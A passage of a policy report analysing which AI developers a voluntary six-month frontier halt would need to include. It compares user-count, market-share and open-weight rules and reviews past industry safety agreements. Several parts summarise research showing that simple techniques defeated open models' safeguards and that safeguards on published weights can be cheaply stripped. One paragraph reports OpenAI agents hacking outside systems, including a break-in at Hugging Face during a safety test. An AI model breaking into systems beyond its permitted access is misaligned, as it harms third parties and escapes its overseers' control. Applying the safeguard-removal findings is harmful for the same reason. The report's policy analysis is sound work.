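A halt would apply worldwide, so the club needs a worldwide threshold. The rule tested here counts a company as a frontier developer if it has at least 100 million monthly users. User counts are the company's own figures where available and independent estimates otherwise.

Most of the figures below come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which compared five assistants in October 2026. The estimates are by Sensor Tower, which measures app use and applied the same method to each assistant. Google's newest figure is from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) confirms that it counts monthly users.

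| Assistant | Developer | Company's figure | Sensor Tower, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion monthly |
| Gemini | Google | 1 billion monthly, October 2026 | 662 million monthly |
| Meta AI | Meta | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | not given |
| Claude | Anthropic | none published | 245 million monthly |
| Grok | xAI | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | not given |

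All five developers in the comparison have enough users to qualify. This list is a minimum, because the comparison leaves out Microsoft's Copilot and the main Chinese assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Doubao probably has enough users to qualify, and some of the others may too.

The numbers in the table are less precise than they look. Google announced 900 million Gemini users, but Sensor Tower estimated 662 million for the same month. Meta hasn't updated its total since May 2025. SpaceX gave Grok's figure in its stock market filing without explaining how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X. If most of those people only tapped a button under a post, xAI's place on the list would be doubtful.

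A different threshold would also change the list. A threshold of 150 million users would exclude xAI. Following the DSA, which uses about a tenth of the population, would put the threshold at roughly 800 million users worldwide. OpenAI, Google and Meta would meet it by their own figures, but Google would not by Sensor Tower's. A threshold of a tenth of the largest assistant's users would be 110 million or 120 million, depending on which ChatGPT figure the club chose. Grok, with 117 million users, would meet only the lower one.

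More companies will also pass a fixed user threshold as AI use spreads, just as more pass fixed compute and benchmark thresholds over time. Claude's mobile app had an estimated 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. That growth took Anthropic from far below the threshold to well above it, although it remained the same kind of company.

### Market shares and the HHI

A count of members doesn't show whether one company dominates the rest. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

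HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026 give a consistent set of consumer shares, but they cover only three assistants. Business spending could be divided quite differently, because a company that sends millions of automated requests has few accounts and a large bill. The spending shares in the table are invented to illustrate this difference.

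| Developer | Share of the three assistants' users | Squared | Invented share of business spending | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 54.8% | 3,004 | 30% | 900 |
| Google | 33.0% | 1,088 | 20% | 400 |
| Anthropic | 12.2% | 149 | 50% | 2,500 |
| HHI | | 4,241 | | 3,800 |

Both scores are very high, equivalent to markets split evenly among 2.4 and 2.6 companies. But the order has changed completely, with Anthropic going from last to first. Two markets can have a similar HHI and different leaders, so a planner can't use the index to determine whose signature matters most.

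The order of members by size affects the club's stability. In the pricing model described earlier, a member with a share *s* of the joint profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep its promise. If profits followed user numbers, Anthropic would need 0.88 and OpenAI only 0.45, so Anthropic would be the member most at risk of breaking its promise. If profits followed the invented spending shares instead, Anthropic would need 0.5 and Google 0.8. Revenue is probably a better guide than user numbers, because members break their promises for money or a lead, and most users pay nothing.

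The HHI also depends heavily on which companies are included. Adding Meta AI's billion users and Grok's 117 million to the Sensor Tower figures lowers it from 4,241 to about 2,790, equivalent to 3.6 companies of equal size. This is only a rough check because the figures come from different dates and methods. Many people also use more than one assistant, so these aren't true shares of a fixed population. A developer with no users adds nothing to the index, however strong its models are.

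### Large audiences, strong models and no overlap

Meta has about as large an audience as any AI company, because its assistant is built into WhatsApp and Instagram. An agreement about what chatbots may say to teenagers would therefore need to include Meta. Its membership would matter much less in the sample agreement, because its best model was more than six months behind the leader's in September.

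By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had trained five models above the European compute threshold, more than any developer except OpenAI and Google, but Claude's mobile app had only about 9 million monthly users, not counting people who used Claude on the web or through other companies' products. A club that chose its members by number of app users would have left out one of the developers most able to break a halt. A developer doesn't need a large consumer business to score highly on benchmarks, and Moonshot may now be in a similar position. Its Kimi K3 was third on Epoch's index in September, but Kimi isn't among the five assistants that The News in Data compared.

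Suppose a developer trains the strongest model in the world and lets only its own 3,000 employees use it. Röttger and colleagues would count those employees as users, but their threshold is 100 million. If the developer also runs a popular chatbot, it is already in the club and its promise covers the in-house model. If it sells nothing, the rule misses it, as market definition would.

One could extend the rule to any developer with a strong enough model, regardless of how many users it has. That would catch all the difficult cases, but it would identify them by capability rather than by number of users.

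### Harm from products and danger from building

Defining frontier developers by number of users works well for harms that add up person by person. If an assistant gives one user in 10,000 dangerous medical advice each month, that advice reaches 100,000 people if the assistant has a billion users and 100 if it has a million. Röttger and colleagues make the same argument about political bias, stereotypes and misinformation. Each conversation has a small effect, but a widely used model can gradually shift what a whole society believes, even if it isn't especially capable.

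They contrast these risks with those of frontier capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They argue that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so its harms are probably less severe. But they think those harms are almost certainly already happening through ordinary use, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic harms are.

The danger of a much stronger model depends far less on how many people use it. A single capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm, and that attacker could be an employee or someone who stole the weights. The number of users still matters for misuse, since a billion users include more would-be criminals than a thousand. If developers lose control of a model, it could do damage before it has any customers.

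Agreements on deployment and agreements on development therefore need different members. The first kind limits what companies offer to the public, for example through a promise not to sell romantic chatbots to children, while the second limits what they build. The sample agreement does both, but user numbers can't be used to decide which companies its ban on building should cover.

Even for deployment, the total number of users can be a poor measure of risk. A companion app with 5 million users, most of them teenagers, could do more harm to minors than a general assistant with 100 million. An agreement to protect children should therefore be based on how many users are minors.

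### Do users pay for the race?

The best case for using user numbers to decide which companies a halt covers is financial. Users bring in subscription and advertising revenue, which pays for the chips that train the next model. Investors also put money into companies whose audiences are growing. On this view, the developers with the most users are the ones who can afford to keep racing, so a club of large deployers would consist of the strongest builders.

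Defining frontier developers by number of users has some merit. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and Radar Digital reports that over 100,000 advertisers had used OpenAI's advertising platform by October 2026. Audience size has also corresponded to capability to some degree, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all rank near the top on both.

But a company's number of AI users is only loosely related to how much it can spend on training. Google could keep funding frontier training for years even if nobody used the Gemini app. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Xinhua attributes Alphabet's revenue growth mainly to search and cloud computing. At the earlier estimate of up to about $140 million in chip depreciation for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, that quarter's profit would cover almost 290 such runs.

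xAI is an even clearer exception. Epoch AI lists its Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet Grok's reported audience is roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI itself raised $11 billion from investors in November, according to Radar Digital, so even the company with the most popular assistant doesn't live on its users alone. In December its president told staff to give priority to a measure based on the present value of future revenue, and to rely less on the number of active users.

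A rule based on revenue or research spending, like those attached to some compute thresholds, would measure developers' finances more directly than a user count would. It still wouldn't be enough to decide which developers a six-month halt should cover. Income from users determines who can keep competing over several years, but a developer that already has chips and cash can train for six months without earning anything.

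User numbers matter more for keeping members in the self-regulatory group. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* describes Gemini and cheaper Chinese models as already reducing ChatGPT's lead. Members with more users have more to lose by holding back while customers leave, and they will watch the companies that didn't sign more closely.

### Two verdicts

The rule covers any developer whose AI assistant has at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. At least five developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI) qualify, based on figures dated from May 2025 to October 2026.

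Defining frontier developers by number of users could work for agreements that restrict products, because an outsider weakens such an agreement without defeating it. Suppose the members serve 900 of every 1,000 teenagers who use chatbots, and agree to drop a harmful feature that every chatbot offers. If a fifth of those 900 move to outsiders to get it back, 280 teenagers still have the feature, down from 1,000. The benefit would be smaller if the outsiders' products were more dangerous in other ways. Members can also check on each other easily, because anybody can open a competitor's app and look for the feature. The agreement can also be regional, so a promise about European teenagers needs only the companies that European teenagers use.

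The boundary fails for the sample agreement because, without Moonshot, the five companies could hold back the frontier for only about four months. They are the same five American developers that passed the wide benchmark rule. If Alibaba's and DeepSeek's assistants turned out to have enough users, adding those two companies would gain no time unless Moonshot joined too.

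## Defining the market by open availability of models

Moonshot, which is not one of the five big American developers, would cut short a halt by those five. It publishes the weights of its models, so people who have downloaded them can keep using and improving the models whatever Moonshot later promises.

### Two rules about openness

Openness can define the boundary in two opposite ways. The closed rule limits the industry group to developers that keep the weights of their best models private. The publisher rule counts every developer that has published a capable open-weight model, because people can use that model without any group's permission.

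Both start from the fact that open models are hard to control. The closed rule leaves publishers out because they can't make promises about copies they no longer hold. The publisher rule counts them because those copies can defeat other companies' promises. (Hassabis's standards body would cover open and closed models alike.)

Both rules also need a capability test, or they would cover many small models. Here, the closed rule covers a developer if its best model has private weights and beats every model that has been widely deployed for 12 months, the same test as in the wide benchmark rule. The publisher rule covers a developer if it has published a model less than 12 months behind the best closed one. An outsider more than 12 months behind couldn't undo a six-month halt by catching up, even at double its usual speed.

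A rule that separates open developers from closed ones has to be based on each developer's best model, because several companies release both open and closed models. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B as open-weight models, although both companies keep their flagships closed. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch lists its newer Muse Spark as available only through an API.

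### What publication changes

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, filter requests, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the model to private computers and pass it on. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

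Some attackers wouldn't need to spend even that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but British and American government testers found something similar with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

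Openness also has benefits. AISI points out that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular job and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

"Anyone can run it" is a slight exaggeration for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the prices given earlier, those chips cost roughly $430,000 to $860,000. A medium-sized company can afford this, and smaller users can rent access from a hosting company.

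Copies of existing models don't break the sample agreement, because they are below its ceiling, but another company can train them further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the stages after pretraining). Moonshot released the two sets of weights a little over three months apart, and in that time it made about as much progress as closed-model developers make in four months. Another company with enough chips and skilled staff could have downloaded K3 and tried the same thing.

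### Who publishes the strongest models

At least four developers meet the publisher rule. The lags for Moonshot and Amazon come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and Zhipu's comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). For DeepSeek, the table gives a test result that Moonshot published and Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

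| Developer | Open-weight model | Evidence that it is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days behind overall on 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon | Ergo | 177 days behind overall on 3 December 2026 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tests in October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 85.7% on an exploit test where Kimi K3.1 Pro got 81% |

DeepSeek's place is the least certain of the four, because one hacking test is a poor measure of general ability. It probably still qualifies, since a DeepSeek model was only 6.3 months behind on Epoch's index in September.

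Alibaba is hard to classify. It has published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, as available only through an API. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the company has published the weights of the strongest version, Qwen 3.8 Max. Alibaba meets the publisher rule if it has, and the closed rule if it hasn't.

Mistral and Nvidia were far below the wide benchmark rule's cutoff in September, but Mistral's Large 4 is newer than the September scores and might qualify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is well below the cutoff, at about the level of the company's o3-mini from January 2025.

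### How close behind they are

A pessimist about collective restraint could argue that open models are close behind closed ones, that customers accept them as substitutes, and that the publishers of open models won't join a self-regulatory group, so restraint by other developers will fail.

The claim that open models are close behind closed ones has the most data. Raschka's figures use an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Among other well-known models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1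 was 130 and Ergo was 175.

Epoch averaged over time instead. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

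Open models lagged by four months on average. The test behind this figure is generous, because an open model that loses 95 times out of 100 still counts as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

Open models do worse on some specialised tests. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also used longer exercises, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The lag in AISI's 2025 tests was 6 to 10 months.

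AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. By September, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 strong at building complete exploits, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been about five months earlier.

The longest recent estimate is about eight months, which CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4. It tested the model on nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers could not have trained on. Epoch also thinks its own method may understate the gap because of unreleased models and training to public tests, both described earlier.

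The earlier formula says that the standstill lasts for six months or the outsider's lag, whichever is shorter.

| Estimate | Lag | Standstill from a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, best open model, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 6 months |
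| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months | 6 months |

A planner should give the most weight to the three-month figure, because it is the newest and concerns the closest outsider. The hacking results are more encouraging for a narrower agreement. They suggest that members who held back only that ability might get nearly the full six months.

Even three months may be optimistic. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model in Raschka's comparison, came out on 9 November. If Moonshot's next model trails it by 64 to 95 days, as its last two models trailed their closed equivalents, it will match Fable 5.2 between 12 January and 12 February. A halt that began on 5 December would hold back the frontier for five to ten weeks. That period could be longer if Anthropic or OpenAI has stronger unreleased models.

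### Few can train them, and some have help

One reply to the pessimist is that very few organisations can train such models. The final training run costs too little to be what stops the others. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, and by the earlier calculation such a run uses up only about $4 million to $8 million of the chips' value. Other requirements are probably harder to meet, such as hiring skilled staff, paying for failed experiments and getting enough chips. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin.

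Few companies publish models near the frontier, so anyone organizing self-regulation would have to persuade perhaps half a dozen companies rather than the thousands of people who download the models.

Another reply is that open-model developers keep up partly through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse than American models at hacking. If so, K3's general benchmark scores may make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

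Under the sample agreement, members keep selling today's best models, so an outsider can keep learning from them until it reaches the ceiling and has no stronger models to copy. A halt alone would therefore do more to limit how far an outsider gets past the ceiling than to delay it from getting there. To delay it, members would also have to block the copying. If this halved Moonshot's speed, Moonshot would need six months to close a three-month lag while members stood still.

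### Do customers treat them as substitutes?

The best evidence on substitution comes from a joint investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, published by the Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China on 20 November 2026. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses.

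Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would leave out both companies. Download counts would also be unreliable, because they count a download that somebody tries once the same as one that serves millions of customers. DoorDash's engineers, for example, downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

The two committee chairmen are Republicans who want the country to develop American alternatives, and three companies are not a representative sample. But companies have a clear financial reason to switch. AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Moonshot's prices are closer to American ones. It charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus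 5.5, and about the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

These examples mostly involve routine work, which may not require the best model available. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, especially for people who regularly face new problems at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the difference is shrinking, because nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

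The pessimist is right about a growing share of the market, but this matters less for a halt than it first appears. A company that summarises support calls with a cheap open model would do so with or without a halt. A halt might drive away customers who want something stronger than today's best models, but for the first few months no open model offers them that. In the meantime, members lose part of the premium they can charge as open models get closer to theirs.

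Switching can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, the length of the sample agreement. If closed models are as hard to replace, many customers would not finish switching before the halt ended.

### Would publishers join?

Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep publishing their models openly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and leading developers are absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. American policy does little to bring open models under review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not so far cover open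 ones.

But publishers have begun to hold back a little on their own. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

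Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. It is encouraging that Moonshot voluntarily gave up some capability, but the published model was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%.

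Developers that release open models can also stop doing so. Meta has already moved its best models behind an API. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Funding problems may also limit open releases. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later.

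The funding argument doesn't fit every company. Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value was $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. That is more than 600 times its revenue, so Zhipu can probably raise a lot of money by selling shares.

Keeping Moonshot's next model private would also solve only part of the problem. Other companies couldn't strip its safeguards or train it further, but Moonshot could still build it, so there would still be a developer outside the halt, about three months behind. For the halt to work, Moonshot would have to stop at the ceiling, whether or not it kept publishing weaker models.

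The followers would give up less than the leaders, as they would under the wide benchmark rule. Moonshot would have to pause for only about three months, and Amazon, which is about six months behind, would barely have to pause.

### Does restraint therefore fail?

If closed developers halt alone, they get perhaps three months instead of six. That could be enough for a modest purpose, such as finishing a set of safety tests or preparing defences against a new kind of cyberattack. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare.

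However, the standstill would end worse if a publisher passed the ceiling than if a closed outsider did. A closed developer would have sole control of the strongest model in the world and could still monitor its users, whereas a publisher that released the weights would make that model available to everybody, including people who intend to remove its safeguards. Misuse of an open model has already caused harm on a smaller scale in South Korea, where several large banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of one another in September and October 2026. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee say that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

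A club of closed developers would then have little reason to continue its halt, because its members would be giving up revenue to hold back a capability that anyone could download. The pessimist's conclusion is therefore right about a full six-month halt by closed developers alone, but wrong if it means they could achieve nothing.

### Developers, adapters and hosts

Far more companies use open models than create them. DoorDash's 25 deployed model families come from a much shorter list of developers. Epoch's table lists Kimi K2.5 twice, once from Moonshot and once through the hosting company Fireworks. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can also change a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Nobody could therefore compile a complete list of the companies that use open models.

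Most companies that adapt open models should not count as frontier AI developers. Airbnb's version of Qwen may be better at answering guests, but the adaptation does not bring it close to the frontier. If every company that adapts a model counted, holiday rental and food delivery companies would take part in negotiations over the future of AI development.

The exception is a company that starts with a strong open model and adds a very large amount of training, as Moonshot did with its own K3. Such a company is effectively a developer, and the club could treat it as one if its additional training exceeded a set amount of compute. That would close the gap in California's definition described earlier. But the company would still have to agree to join, and a planner might not learn of the company before it released its model.

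Hosting companies don't control which models other developers build, so they can't enforce a halt on building by signing. They could reduce the use of a model above the ceiling by refusing to host it, since few customers would buy 18 expensive chips to run it themselves. The agreement should also say whether "release" includes hosting a model from a company that hasn't signed. Otherwise Amazon or Google could sign, stop building stronger models, and then offer their cloud customers a stronger one from Moonshot.

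### Counts and verdicts

The closed rule covers any developer that keeps the weights of its best model private, if that model beats every model that has been widely deployed for 12 months. On Epoch's scores from 1 September 2026, at least five developers qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Alibaba would be the sixth if it keeps Qwen 3.8 Max private. The rule fails the six-month test because Moonshot, which was 93 days behind on 3 December, could end the standstill after about three months.

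The publisher rule covers any developer that has published a model less than 12 months behind the best closed one. In data up to 3 December 2026, at least four developers qualify: Moonshot, Amazon, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Alibaba would be the fifth if it has published Qwen 3.8 Max, and Mistral might also qualify with Large 4. A self-regulatory group made up only of publishers fails immediately, because Anthropic and OpenAI are already ahead and would continue developing models.

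Combining the two rules gives ten developers, since Alibaba qualifies under one or the other. They are the eight developers from the wide benchmark rule plus Zhipu and Amazon, so measuring capability alone would identify all but those two. Ten equal members need a discount factor of 0.9. They could probably sustain a six-month halt if all four Chinese developers joined and no outside company with enough chips trained a published model past the ceiling.

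## Who joined the agreements made so far

No agreement yet includes all ten of those developers. Members of the existing agreements commit mainly to safety research, testing, published plans and audits, which is far less than a six-month halt. But the membership lists show which companies get invited and which are willing to sign.

### The early lists, 2023 to 2025

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund safety research and share what they learn about risks.

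On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, four of those six companies pass the Forum's capability test. Amazon and Microsoft don't, but both sell other developers' models through their cloud businesses, and the Forum also admits companies that deploy frontier models at scale. xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek also pass but weren't among the six. A company that passes the test still has to want to join and meet the Forum's other conditions.

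Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul organised by the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, bringing the total to 20.

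The Seoul text sets no threshold for joining, and the list of companies that joined reflects South Korea's role as host. It includes Samsung and Naver, two South Korean companies that few people would have put at the frontier. Seven of the ten developers identified above also joined, more than are known to have joined any other agreement discussed here. The three that did not join were Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

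In one of the Seoul promises, each company agreed to define levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each company sets its own levels, so one that feared losing its lead could set them high. Each also judges for itself whether it has reached them, and if one company stops, the others have no duty to stop too.

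The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks, by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but they were slow to do so. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) covers an update of the International AI Safety Report, written by international experts, which found that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. If the total was exactly 12, no more than five companies had a framework when the year began, a few weeks before the deadline. If all 12 were also Seoul signatories, 60% of the signatories had published one by November, nine months late in some cases. These figures cover only the publication of a document, which is the easiest part of the promise.

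The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, works differently because it is tied to a law, the AI Act. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign, and signing gives it a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, so the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP largely determines which providers have the heavier duties.

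By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small European firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer had signed. Meta's refusal weakened the code less than it would have weakened a purely voluntary pact, because Meta has to obey the Act either way.

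In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed their own set of safety commitments, organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, and the obvious criterion for joining was nationality. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research.

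The Seoul and Chinese lists together include at least nine of the ten developers that a halt would need. This is more encouraging than either list alone, because almost every important developer has been willing to promise something about safety. But DeepSeek and Anthropic have promised each other nothing, and a halt would require each to believe that the other was keeping the same promise at the same time.

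### An alliance of more than 120 companies

In July 2026, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. By August it had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them.

At most seven of the first 120 members could be frontier developers, because three of the ten did not join. In the pricing model described earlier, a club of 120 equal members needs a discount factor of 0.992 to keep its agreement. Even if every member kept its word, the two leading developers would continue outside the agreement.

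A membership this large makes more sense for protecting open models than for restraining their development. When somebody finds a flaw in an open model, the companies that run copies of it have to install the fix, and far more companies run open models than develop them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in a large membership, because companies that run their own models need chips.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

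On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the same document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump signed an executive order that day telling the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".)

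The document is one page long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), the companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop the models from hacking. Outside evaluators are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board is to review internal reports on the controls.

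On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In one incident during a safety test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models and code. A board committee of independent directors might have acted on the warnings if it had seen them. But the committee is supposed to work from internal reports, and executives who dismiss a warning may also leave it out of those reports. The outside evaluators would be a better safeguard if they could talk to staff directly.

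The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, but catching criminals who misuse a model is different from checking whether a signatory has held its audit. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the document in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

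The signatories disagree about what they have started. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called the pact only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. People with such different aims could sign it because it doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is whether anybody should slow down.

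The list of signatories doesn't exactly match any of the four definitions. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI pass the wide benchmark rule, the user rule and the closed-weight rule. Nvidia passes only the compute rule, but it sells the chips that much of the industry depends on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was sitting beside Trump.

There is a reasonable case for including Nvidia, because a chip supplier could help verify compliance with a limit on large training runs. But the Joint Commitment does not give Nvidia that role. Its duties concern a company's own models, and Nvidia's models matter less to a halt than its chips do.

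The absence of some companies is easier to explain by politics than by technology. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek pass the wide benchmark rule, but a White House meeting about American leadership in AI was unlikely to include them. Microsoft and Amazon also did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed at Seoul.

If these six companies adopted the sample agreement instead, Moonshot could still end it early, after three or four months. Nvidia's signature would not lengthen that period and would make the group slightly harder to keep together.

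### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

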